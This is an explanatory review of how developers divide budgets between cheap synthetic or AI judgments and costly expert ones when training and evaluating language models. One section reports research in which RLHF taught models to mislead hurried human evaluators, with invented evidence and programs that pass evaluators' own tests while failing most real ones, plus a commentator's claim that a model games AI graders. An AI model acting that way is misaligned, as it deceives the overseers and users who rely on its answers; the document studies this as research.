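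The experiment also treated every good label as correct, but experts can be wrong about difficult work. Its budgets left out the 8,000 correct labels from which the small model learned each task before it labelled anything. At $1 each, those would cost almost twice as much as the largest budget in the table. A developer can avoid this expense by hiring less skilled people instead of training a labelling model.

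### Human and synthetic comparisons for the same money

Preference comparisons have no official answers, so a developer who wants good ones usually pays people to make them. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) tested whether human comparisons are worth the price. They estimated that a human comparison costs $1.30, and calculated that a synthetic one costs about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summarisation. For $1,000, a developer could buy 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness comparisons.

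To make the synthetic comparisons, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote user requests and two answers to each. A model with 32 billion parameters then chose between the answers 32 times, and the majority choice counted as the preferred answer. The human comparisons came from public datasets, including NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 and a set of Reddit summaries that OpenAI had collected. The researchers trained three base models, Olmo, Llama and Qwen, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each model first to imitate the preferred answers and then on the pairs, using direct preference optimisation. An LLM judge then compared each model's answers on 2,048 new prompts with reference answers.

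At every budget from $100 to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as every human source. Most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars. Beyond that, more synthetic data helped little and sometimes made results worse. For example, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget rose to $1,000. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the quality of the synthetic data limited the gains, since one small model wrote all of it and one model judged it.

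Human data needed a much larger budget. With a $13,000 budget, enough for 10,000 comparisons, HelpSteer3 beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. On summarisation, human data didn't beat the best synthetic result for any of the models. Llama's win rate was 59% with human data and 72% with the best synthetic set.

A small amount of human data could make a model worse. Without training, Qwen's summaries won 41% of comparisons. After training on $300 of human data, they won only 20%, and Qwen needed about $7,800 of data to get back to 41%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small dataset can damage an existing skill before there is enough data to improve it.

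The source of the human judgments also mattered. Training on one dataset, in which people's preferences were inferred from the scores of Reddit comments, made all three models less helpful than before.

The synthetic data could have been cheaper still. About 99% of its cost came from asking the judge model to vote 32 times on each pair. On average, 92% of the votes on a helpfulness pair agreed with the majority, so a single vote would usually have given the same label, and it would have cut the price of a comparison to about a twentieth of a cent.

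### How far to trust the price and the judge

The $1.30 estimate comes from a 2022 project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 items. It covers labour only, and the datasets in the experiment may have cost more or less to collect. Banerjee and colleagues repeated the calculation with prices from $1.00 to $1.60 and reached the same conclusions. Human data became competitive at 10,000 comparisons, which $1,000 would buy only if each cost about 10 cents, so a better estimate is unlikely to reverse the result. Paying experts would make human data even less competitive, unless the models learned much more from their comparisons.

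The LLM judge is a bigger concern because it may favour the same kinds of output as the model that labelled the synthetic data, which would give an advantage to the models trained on that data. Two of the researchers checked the judge on 50 comparisons per task, and it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other, but a check this small doesn't rule out the bias.

The models trained on synthetic data wrote shorter answers, so a preference for long answers does not explain the result. On summarisation, though, brevity may have helped them. The judge was instructed to mark down summaries that were longer than the post, repeated themselves or included the model's planning. Models trained on human data wrote summaries averaging 213 tokens, compared with 92 for those trained on synthetic data. Part of the advantage of synthetic data may therefore come from learning to write a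 short summary and stop, which a model can learn without good judgments about content.

Both sources supplied only holistic comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show whether $13,000 of detailed human critiques would have raised the ceiling further, or whether people would have caught faults that the synthetic judge missed.

### Why mixing helped in one study but not the other

Banerjee and colleagues also tried mixtures, but only at a budget of $13,000 and with 95% to 99% of the money spent on human data. No mixture clearly beat the better of the two sources alone. With every mixture, Llama's summaries won 52% to 56% of comparisons, fewer than with either source alone.

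Mallen and Belrose may have got a different result because their model saw the good labels last, so training on them could correct what it had learned from the weak ones. Banerjee and colleagues combined the two sources in one training run, where synthetic examples still outnumbered human ones because they were cheap. For helpfulness, spending 95% of the money on people bought 9,500 human comparisons, and the remaining 5% bought about 64,000 synthetic ones.

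The human and synthetic comparisons also differed in more than label quality. They covered different prompts and answers, whereas Mallen and Belrose's weak and good labels covered the same questions. The models learned to imitate the preferred answers from both sources, so they may have ended up with a blend of two styles. Mallen and Belrose's good labels were also correct by definition, while the human choices contained mistakes, which made them less useful for correcting the synthetic ones.

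The budget could matter too. Mallen and Belrose found mixtures useful only at budgets where adding weak labels no longer helped much but good labels were not yet plentiful. Banerjee and colleagues tested mixtures at a single budget, which may have been outside that range. Neither study tested these explanations separately.

A mixture worked well in an earlier experiment. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Multi-fidelity Learning for Cost-effective Adaptation of Language Model*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on four financial and medical tasks, using 200 human labels and 800 from GPT-3.5. It did better on all four tasks than a model trained on 600 human labels, and on two of them it did nearly as well as a model trained on 1,000.

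The human labels in that experiment also improved GPT-3.5's labels. Before GPT-3.5 labelled an item, the system found similar items that people had already labelled and put them in the prompt as examples. People also labelled the items where the model's confidence was lowest, which probably accounts for some of the gain. The "human" labels were the datasets' existing answers, so this experiment, like Mallen and Belrose's, shows what a mixture can do when the good labels are reliable.

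### Written demonstrations or comparisons

In the comparison with synthetic data, a budget of $1,000 bought only 769 human examples. That may be too few for comparisons to help much, however good they are. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied how to divide a budget between comparisons and demonstrations. They tried budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples on summarisation, helpfulness, following instructions and grade-school mathematics. At each budget, they tested mixes in which demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the examples.

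With fewer than about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more examples, the best mix included a growing share of comparisons. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples that were one-quarter demonstrations worked as well as 20,000 that were three-quarters demonstrations.

Training without demonstrations worked poorly, especially in mathematics. The base model often replied with a single word or phrase, and comparisons alone did not reliably teach it to show its working in the required format. Direct preference optimisation penalises large departures from the original model, which may make it hard to learn a new way of answering. With a budget of 10,000 examples, using a tenth or less of them for demonstrations largely solved the problem and improved results by 15% to 20%. In mathematics, however, even the best division was only modestly better than demonstrations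 alone.

These results are based on the number of examples, which assumes that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same. Raghavendra and colleagues estimated that a human demonstration costs $0.50 to $1.00 and a human comparison $0.67. Synthetic demonstrations cost about twice as much as synthetic comparisons. The researchers then recalculated the results with the price of a demonstration ranging from one-fifth to ten times the price of a comparison. At most of these prices, it still made sense to buy some demonstrations first and then spend more on comparisons. Spending most of the money on demonstrations made sense only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

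A developer can get close to peak performance without finding the exact best split between demonstrations and comparisons. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that on most tasks, between 55% and 75% of the possible range of splits reached at least 90% of peak performance. This share generally grew with model size, and when demonstrations became more expensive relative to comparisons.

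Wang and colleagues suggest testing five splits on a small model, keeping those within 5% or 10% of its best result, and using the midpoint of the range they span for the large model. In tests on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the chosen split came within 5% of the large model's best result 94.3% of the time, and within 10% of it 97.1% of the time.

These success rates are less impressive than they look because a wide range of splits counts as a success. If more than half of all splits are acceptable, a developer who chose a middle one might often succeed without testing anything. The 5% tolerance can also hide a meaningful loss, since a model that falls 5% short of a peak accuracy of 90% is right 85.5% of the time and makes 45% more errors. Larger models appear more flexible partly because 5% of a higher score allows a bigger drop.

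The analysis also starts at 5,000 examples, because results below that were too erratic. A project that can collect only a few hundred expert judgments has to rely on the earlier finding that demonstrations work better when the budget is small. But demonstrations can take much longer to write when the work is difficult. If a specialist needs five hours to write a good research proposal and two hours to compare a pair, 100 demonstrations take as much time as 250 comparisons. Demonstrations also require an expert who can produce the work, not just recognise the better of two attempts.

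## Deciding item by item when to pay for the better judgment

The experiments with weak and good labels used one mixture for a whole dataset. But some items need an expert more than others, and a developer who could recognise them in advance could save the expert's time for those. Researchers have tried this in both training and measurement.

### A translation system that chose its own feedback

Kreutzer and Riezler (2019), in *Self-Regulated Interactive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, built a German-to-English translation system that chose what kind of feedback to get on each sentence. They call this self-regulated learning. The system had already learned from general text, and they adapted it to TED talks in batches of 32 sentences:

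1. A second network, the regulator, read each German sentence and the system's draft translation.
2. It chose a full correction, markings on the correct words, self-training or no feedback. In self-training, the system practised reproducing its own draft with part of its network switched off.
3. The translation system learned from the feedback on the whole batch.
4. The regulator received a reward and became more likely to repeat choices that earned high ones.

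The reward was

reward = (gain in translation quality on a separate set of sentences) / (cost of the feedback + 1)

A program, not people, produced the corrections and markings by comparing each draft with an existing human translation. Each character changed in a correction counted as one unit of human effort, as did each word clicked in a marking, and self-training counted as zero. In the table, BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

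| Feedback | Cost in units | BLEU on new TED talks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.84 |
| Corrections only | 417,000 | 25.60 |
| Markings only | 32,000 | 25.10 |
| Self-training only | 0 | 25.33 |
| Regulator choosing corrections or markings | 88,000 | 25.27 |
| Regulator that could also choose self-training | 18,000 | 25.23 |
| Regulator that could also skip sentences | 68,000 | 25.23 |

The regulator that used the least human effort achieved about half the gain of full corrections with 1/23 of the effort. But self-training alone did at least as well with no human effort, so the regulator's choices added little on this test.

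The regulator also didn't learn to recognise difficult sentences. Kreutzer and Riezler found that it behaved very similarly to a simple rule that ignores the sentence, picks the kind of feedback with the best average reward 75% of the time, and otherwise picks another at random. In one case, the system had translated "She reaches into her purse and hands him a 20" as "It attacks their wallets and gives him a twist". The regulator chose self-training, so the system trained on its own mistranslation.

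The design of the reward helps to explain this. The reward measured only the gain from a whole batch, so it didn't show which sentence had been worth correcting. It was also immediate, which favoured low-effort feedback over corrections that would bring later gains. Once total effort passed roughly 80,000 to 120,000 units, full corrections gave better translations than the regulators did. These effort totals leave out the 2,385 human-translated sentences that the researchers used to measure the gain after each batch.

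The regulators did better when the researchers applied them, without further training, to translations of books. The regulator that chose between corrections and markings scored 15.00 BLEU, compared with 14.87 for full corrections and 14.73 for self-training. The regulators also beat a standard method that requests full corrections for the sentences where the system's confidence is lowest. Literary translations are often loose, which may make them poor material for corrections. These small differences are uncertain because the researchers tested only the best run of each regulator on books.

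### How long people take to mark and correct

Counting keystrokes leaves out the time people spend reading and thinking. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) measured both keystrokes and time in *Correct Me If You Can*. Ten German speakers, most of them translation students, each marked the wrong words in 100 machine-translated sentences and corrected 100 others. Correcting took about 20 times as many clicks and keystrokes per character as marking, but only about five times as long. A regulator that counts keystrokes will therefore overestimate how much longer corrections take than markings.

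The researchers then trained an English-to-German system on the results. The table gives BLEU and translation error rate. The error rate estimates how much editing a translation would need to match a human one, so lower is better.

| Training data | BLEU | Translation error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.9 | 58.6 |
| 1,042 marked sentences | 24.6 | 57.4 |
| 1,035 corrected sentences | 24.6 | 57.4 |
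| One-fifth of the corrected sentences | 24.1 | 57.9 |
| Sentences with random marks | 24.1 | 58.1 |
| One score per sentence, calculated from the marks | 24.5 | 57.6 |

Marking one sentence took a fifth as long as correcting one, so the second and fourth rows compare the two methods at equal annotation time. Markings did better on both measures in the table and equally well on a third. They became the better use of time only after about five and a half hours of total annotation.

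The last row is more surprising. Replacing the marks with the share of words marked in each sentence barely changed the result, so knowing where the errors were added little. A quick rating might not have worked as well, though, because somebody still had to mark the words to produce the score. Even random marks improved the system a little, which suggests that some of the benefit came just from training on TED talks.

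Markings couldn't show a missing word or wrong word order. Annotators making corrections tended to rewrite acceptable translations, and they left only 0.3% of sentences unchanged, whereas those using markings left 26% unmarked. When annotators could choose a method for each sentence, they chose markings 62% of the time. But they did not agree on which sentences suited which method, so a regulator could not learn a rule from their choices.

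Burnat (2026), in *QUIVER*, tested a rule that does respond to the problem. A program searched for the best compromise between conflicting goals and put questions to a simulated decision-maker. It could ask which of two options was better, or how much one quality would have to change to make the options equally good. The more detailed question cost 15% more, a figure taken from a study of 83 roofing professionals. The program asked it only when

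(information from the detailed question) / (information from the comparison) > (price of the detailed question) / (price of the comparison)

Detailed questions made up 13% to 20% of all questions on the easiest problems and 35% on the hardest. This is only weak evidence for seeking more detail as problems get harder, because results on the hardest problem varied so much across five runs that the program's advantage over simpler methods could be due to chance.

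### Sending doubtful comparisons to a better judge

A developer can also keep the question the same and choose who answers it. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had a language model label every comparison and asked people to relabel only the ones it had probably got wrong:

1. The language model picks the better answer in each pair.
2. A reward model learns from these choices and then scores the same pairs.
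3. If the reward model strongly prefers the answer that the language model rejected, the method reverses the label without asking anyone.
4. People label the next most doubtful pairs.
5. A new reward model learns from the human labels and the language model's most reliable ones, and the process repeats.

This can work because the reward model learns the general pattern in the labels, so a label that breaks the pattern stands out. On two public datasets, one of chatbot conversations and one of summaries, the method produced labels about as accurate as full human annotation while people labelled only 6% to 7% of the pairs. Models trained on these labels beat models trained on a complete set of human labels, which the researchers attribute to careful data selection.

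The method is worse at catching mistakes that follow a pattern. If the language model consistently rates longer answers higher, the reward model will probably learn the same bias and confidently agree with the language model, so those pairs won't reach a person. As a safeguard, people check a sample of the pairs where the two models agree most strongly. The sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or under 100 pairs in a dataset of 100,000. A sample this small could reveal that the language model has badly misunderstood the task, but would easily miss a subtle bias.

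In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), Xu, Lu and colleagues tested whether sending uncertain items to a stronger judge works better than sending random ones. They trained a fast reward model on about 6,800 human comparisons and sent the pairs with uncertain predictions to DeepSeek-R1, a slower but more accurate judge. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| Share of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
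|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 9% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 24% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 43% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

Sending the most uncertain 43% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 achieved most of the improvement available from sending all of them. DeepSeek-R1 took longer on uncertain pairs, but selecting them still gave higher accuracy than random selection when total time was about equal. Checking the most uncertain 24% took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy, while checking a random 43% took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%.

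A reward model's prediction may be uncertain because the pair of answers is unlike anything in its training data, or because the two answers are about equally good. A better judge can help in the first case but has little to add in the second, so Xu and colleagues based their routing on how far each pair was from the training data rather than on how close the predicted scores were.

Training a language model with the combined judge produced smaller gains. On Arena Hard, the win rate was 28.1% with the reward model alone, 28.5% when DeepSeek-R1 judged about 18% of pairs, chosen at random, and 29.8% when it judged about the same share, chosen by uncertainty.

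DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than the reward model overall, so sending it an extra pair usually did no harm. Routing is harder when neither judge is clearly better, as Shi and colleagues found with people and models.

### Correcting a cheap judge's average

A developer who wants to measure a model can't just send the doubtful items to an expert and trust the cheap judge on the rest. If the cheap judge is too generous to answers it feels sure about, nobody will find out. Prediction-powered inference solves this by having the expert rate a random sample of items that the cheap judge has also rated. The estimate is

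average rating = (cheap judge's average on all items) + (expert's average − cheap judge's average on the sample)

Suppose an LLM judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. On a random sample of 200, it passes 81% and an expert passes 74%. The judge's pass rate seems to be 7 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 73%. The correction removes the judge's average bias, however large it is. The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from the sample and is smaller when the judge's mistakes are small or consistent.

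The formula doesn't say how many items the expert should rate. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived the best share for a fixed budget. It depends on two numbers:

- **r** is the price of a cheap rating divided by the price of an expert one.
- **m** is the cheap judge's average squared error, measured against the expert, divided by the variance of the expert's ratings. A perfect judge has m = 0. A judge with m = 1 is no closer to the expert than somebody who gives every item the expert's average rating.

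Let T be the number of items, p the share that the expert also rates, and V the variance of the expert's ratings. If an expert rating costs 1 unit, then

variance of the estimate = (V/T) × (1 − m + m/p)

cost = T × (p + r)

A larger p makes the correction more precise but leaves money for fewer items. With a budget of B, the developer can afford B/(p + r) items. Substituting this for T and multiplying out gives

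variance of the estimate = (V/B) × [m + r(1 − m) + p(1 − m) + rm/p]

Only the last two terms depend on p. One rises with p and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

p = √(r × m / (1 − m))

with a maximum of 1. Because of the square root, a judge that becomes four times cheaper only halves the share of items that the expert should rate.

### When the cheap judge isn't worth buying

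Putting the best p back into the formula also shows whether the cheap judge saves any money. The term in square brackets becomes (√m + √(r(1 − m)))². If the developer pays only the expert, the variance is V/B, so the corresponding term is 1. The cheap judge therefore helps only if √m + √(r(1 − m)) is below 1, which rearranges to

m < ((1 − r)/(1 + r))²

If a cheap rating costs a tenth as much as an expert one, the limit is about 0.67. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend a mixture until m reaches 0.91, because their proof assumes the developer pays for the cheap rating on every item. A developer who can drop the cheap judge should do so at a lower m.

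The table gives the results for r = 0.1. The second column translates m into agreement on yes-or-no questions, assuming the expert says yes half the time.

| m | Agreement with the expert | Share the expert should rate under the formula | Cost of the same precision, compared with the expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95% | 16% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 32% | 87% |
| 0.67 | 83% | 45% | 100% |
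| 0.8 | 80% | 63% | 107% |

A budget of $1,000 pays an expert who charges $10 per item to rate 100 items, which gives a standard error of 5 percentage points. If a judge that costs $1 per item agrees with the expert 95% of the time, the same money pays for the judge to rate 387 items and the expert to rate 61 of them, and the standard error falls to about 3.7 points. If the judge agrees only 80% of the time, the developer should spend everything on the expert.

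A developer can relax these demanding standards by treating the cheap judge's verdicts as probabilities. If the judge is right 80% of the time, the developer can record each yes as 0.8 and each no as 0.2. This lowers m from 0.8 to 0.64, just under the limit, but saves only 2%. A lower price helps more. If the cheap rating costs a hundredth as much as the expert's, which is closer to current prices for AI and human preferences, the same judge saves 26%. Even a free judge could save only 36%, because the expert still has to measure its errors.

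The calculation also assumes that the developer has enough items to rate. In the $1,000 example, the mixture needs 387 answers, while using the expert alone needs 100. A test with only 150 questions would have too few answers for that mixture. Angelopoulos and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Checking hard items more often

Expert time is better used when harder items are more likely to be sent to the expert. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the chance of sending an item should be proportional to the square root of the less accurate judge's expected squared error on it. An item with four times the expected squared error is therefore twice as likely to get an expert rating. Above a certain threshold of expected squared error, the expert rates every item.

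For example, suppose the cheap judge is wrong on 1% of easy items and 19% of hard ones, and half the items are hard. If r = 0.1 and the expert says yes half the time, the best single share is for the expert to rate 26% of all items, and the mixture costs 77% as much as using the expert alone. With separate shares, the expert should rate 8% of the easy items and 36% of the hard ones, which lowers the cost to 61%.

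The expert still checks some of the easy items, so the estimate accounts for the judge's mistakes on them. Each correction is weighted by the inverse of the item's chance of being checked, which keeps the average unbiased. If an item had a 10% chance of reaching the expert, a correction to it counts ten times, because it also represents nine similar items that the expert didn't see.

The rule is hardest to use at the start, because a developer has to know how wrong the cheap judge is before deciding how often to check it. The developer can estimate the judge's errors from an earlier evaluation of similar models, or have the expert rate the first 200 items and estimate the errors from those ratings.

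The researchers tried both on comparisons of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The expensive rating was the majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one came from a small Gemma model. With estimates from comparisons of other models, the item-by-item method reached a typical error of 5 percentage points for about 40% of the cost of using the expensive rating alone.

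Rating the first 200 items brought smaller gains. For a short test, this preparation would take more ratings than the test itself, because the expensive judge alone needs at most 100 to reach an error of 5 points. The preparation is worthwhile when the developer needs a more precise result or plans to reuse the estimates for later models.

Varying the rate of checks by item often improved little on the best single rate. On the full set of Chatbot Arena comparisons and on a set of factual questions with human ratings, the cheap judge's confidence varied little and didn't predict its mistakes very well. A version of the item-by-item method that used the judge's true errors did much better. A developer without a reliable measure of difficulty may therefore do nearly as well with random checks at the best single rate, which are also much simpler to run.

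### Choosing among several cheap judges

Developers often have several AI judges at different prices. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to this case. The procedure starts with items that every judge, including the expert, has rated. It uses them to estimate how closely the judges' ratings correlate, then calculates how many further items to send to each judge or combination of judges. It sets these numbers in advance and doesn't choose judges item by item.

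In the main experiments, the researchers fixed the number of fully rated items at 250 and varied the budget for AI judges. With a small budget, the procedure mostly used the cheapest judge. As the budget grew, it added costlier judges, much as good labels replaced weak ones in the experiment by Mallen and Belrose. The procedure's estimates were more accurate than those of the simpler methods at every budget the researchers tried.

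The more expensive judge wasn't always better value. On Chatbot Arena, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts followed human preferences no more closely than those of the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, so using Pro alone was never the best choice. In a test of mathematical solutions, letting Gemini 2.5 Pro think for longer made its verdicts follow the true answers more closely but did not reduce its overall bias. That bias did little harm because the fully rated items were used to correct it.

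In one experiment, the 95% intervals became slightly too narrow with the largest AI budgets and contained the true value about 94% of the time. This didn't happen when the number of fully rated items grew with the budget, so a developer who buys many more AI ratings should also buy some more expert ones.

### What the formula leaves out

These methods estimate an average, which can be accurate even when the corrected ratings of individual items make no sense. Suppose the cheap judge gives an answer 1, the expert gives it 0, and the answer had a 10% chance of reaching the expert. Its corrected rating is 1 − 1/0.1, or −9. Across many items, such values offset the cheap judge's unchecked mistakes, but a reward model would learn little from training on a rating of −9 for this answer. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their theory to fitting regressions and similar statistical models, but not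 to the neural networks that developers use as reward models.

The formula also puts no value on finding out what went wrong, so a developer who follows it would never pay for a critique.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the expert's rating is correct. If experts pass too many confident but wrong answers, the estimate will be too high, and a larger budget will make it more precise without correcting the bias.

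Random mistakes by the expert don't bias an average score in this way, but they can make a good, cheap judge look bad. Suppose an expert makes random mistakes on 20% of yes-or-no questions, while an AI judge that costs a tenth as much is always right. The two disagree 20% of the time, so m = 0.8, and under the formula the developer should drop the judge and spend the whole budget on the expert. As work gets harder and experts make more mistakes, a developer using the same calculation can keep shifting more of the budget to experts even if their judgments have become less reliable than the AI judge's.

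## Work that experts struggle to judge

The formulas for dividing a budget between cheap and expert ratings assume that the expert's verdict is correct. That assumption becomes less reliable as the work gets harder, and how to respond depends on why the work is hard.

| What makes the work hard to judge | Example | What to buy |
|---|---|---|
| It takes a long time to read | A financial model with a 30-page report | More time per item |
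| It needs rare skill | A graduate-level chemistry question | A specialist |
| Experts cannot settle it by reading | Whether a safety technique will work on future models | An experiment or another measurement |

### When outsiders cannot find the answer

Rein and colleagues released GPQA in 2023 as a test that people could not pass by searching the web. It has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, even though they had unrestricted web access and spent over 30 minutes on average. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65% right, or 74% after adjusting for mistakes found later.

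Guessing would score 25%, so if people either know an answer or guess, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%. Hiring more outsiders would be an expensive way to close that gap. It would take about 30 of them, or 15 hours of work in total, for their most common answer to be right as often as one expert's, assuming their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options.

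The experts' own scores show that one specialist's verdict is not a safe answer key. Models now have some of the rare skill too. GPT-4 scored 39% on the hardest 198 questions when the test came out, and later models have done much better.

### When a comparison takes an hour

Comparing two finished pieces of professional work can take much of a morning, while choosing between two chat answers takes seconds. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) collected realistic tasks from 44 occupations, with results such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. On 220 of the tasks, professionals from the same occupation compared models' work with a human expert's, without labels showing which was which.

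Each comparison took over an hour on average. A professional's first review of a given task took 109 minutes and cost $86, while doing the task took 404 minutes and cost $361. The team collected nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 for each model. At an hour each, those comparisons would take one person about a year of full-time work.

Even after this effort, experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. An automated grader matched the experts' judgments 66% of the time and cost far less, but Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute. It could not grade some of the tasks.

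The time spent on review also limits how much work a model can save. Suppose an expert reviews the model's attempt and does the task from scratch if the attempt isn't good enough. Then

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × time to do the task

where w is the share of attempts that are good enough. The model's time is small, so this saves time only if w is above 109/404, or 27%. GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as a professional, but only 39% of its attempts beat the human's work, so the whole process was just 12% faster. With GPT-4o, at 12.5%, it was slower than having the expert do everything. Even a perfect model could make the process only about 3.7 times as fast while an expert spends 109 minutes on every result.

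Ten minutes of comments would lengthen a 109-minute review by only 9%. The GDPval experts wrote detailed justifications, which showed that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while the other leading models more often failed to follow instructions. The researchers then wrote a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its layouts. The prompt eliminated black squares that had appeared in over half of GPT-5's PDFs and raised the model's win rate by 5 percentage points.

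A comparison alone also doesn't show how bad the losing work is. When other experts graded GPT-5's work that had lost to a human's, they most often called it acceptable but weaker. They called about 3% of the failures catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of the ratings, they thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's.

### Training against a hurried judge

A developer can cut these costs by giving judges less time, but a model trained on hurried judgments may learn to exploit them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF.

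In the question-answering task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions, and the evaluators did not know which version of the model they were judging.

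The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from choices on Chatbot Arena, and the other from people's judgments of similar arguments, made without a time limit. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

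| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena choices | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, untimed judgments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed, but in the version trained on untimed judgments, evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. They were not putting in less effort, since they used the full three minutes both times and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

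Training can teach a model to make mistakes that its judge misses, even if the model has no intention to deceive, because a wrong answer that the judge approves earns the same reward as a right one. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers and the judge catches 60. Training makes answers like those 60 less likely and answers like the other 40 more likely, so a growing share of the remaining mistakes are the kind the judge misses. Correct answers earn the reward too, but on a hard task the model may more easily learn to produce wrong answers that look right.

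The trained models' mistakes fit this explanation. Their wrong answers included more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the first test its evaluator tried. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed all of the evaluator's tests.

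Second opinions also lose their value after RLHF. If all wrong answers were equally convincing and evaluators judged independently, a majority vote of five evaluators would lower the approval rate for wrong answers from 41% to about 33% before RLHF, but raise it from 65% to 77% afterward.

The problem comes from the judgments, not from reinforcement learning itself. When Wen and colleagues trained with correct labels instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. But removing the time limit may not be enough, because the reward model based on untimed judgments caused about as many extra false approvals as the one based on Chatbot Arena data. The untimed judgments covered arguments by people and GPT-4, so the reward model was not trained on the kinds of argument the new model learned to write. Collecting new judgments during training might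 have helped.

The experiment used models with 7 billion parameters, which are now small and old, but the underlying incentive remains and can also apply when the judge is a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, suggests that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wants. This is a commentator's view and not a measurement.

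Evaluators gave only verdicts and their confidence in them, and the researchers leave open whether detailed feedback would be harder to exploit. Asking evaluators to mark where the passage supports each quotation would probably expose invented evidence, but it would do less against real quotations the model had chosen selectively.

### Research proposals

More time and skill may not be enough to judge a research proposal, because its value depends on results that nobody has yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models could predict which AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

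Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored proposals from 1 to 5, wrote comments and stated their confidence. Each proposal went to four of the researchers, who scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

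| Judgments | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Strong confidence only | 59% | 68% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed barely more often than chance. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, and seems to have helped only with high-confidence judgments, which were less than a fifth of the total. Averaging the two partners' original scores did not help, which suggests that discussion adds something a second score does not. But these comparisons use 44 to 76 pairs of proposals, so the increase from 59% to 68% could be due to chance.

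For the final benchmark, the team kept only pairs on which a researcher reported strong confidence and gave scores at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, and other researchers' scores agreed with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. Because each pair looked clear to at least one expert, that figure overstates how well researchers agree on proposals in general. The scheduled scoring and discussion totaled 90 hours, or about an hour of expert time per benchmark pair.

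The 19 models scored between 41% and 60%, and guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, but the best of 19 guessers could easily reach 60%. Fable 5 may still have some real ability, because its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, and by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

A model that agrees with the expert 60% of the time has almost no value for measurement. Under the formula from Angelopoulos and colleagues, it could save at most 4% of the expert's cost, even if it were free.

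Some of the models' errors came from a shared tendency to give too much credit to proposals that closely answered the research question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question improved their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

The benchmark also can't show whether the researchers were right. A model with better judgment than theirs would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* calculated that researchers spent only about 10 minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. The models also had no web search.

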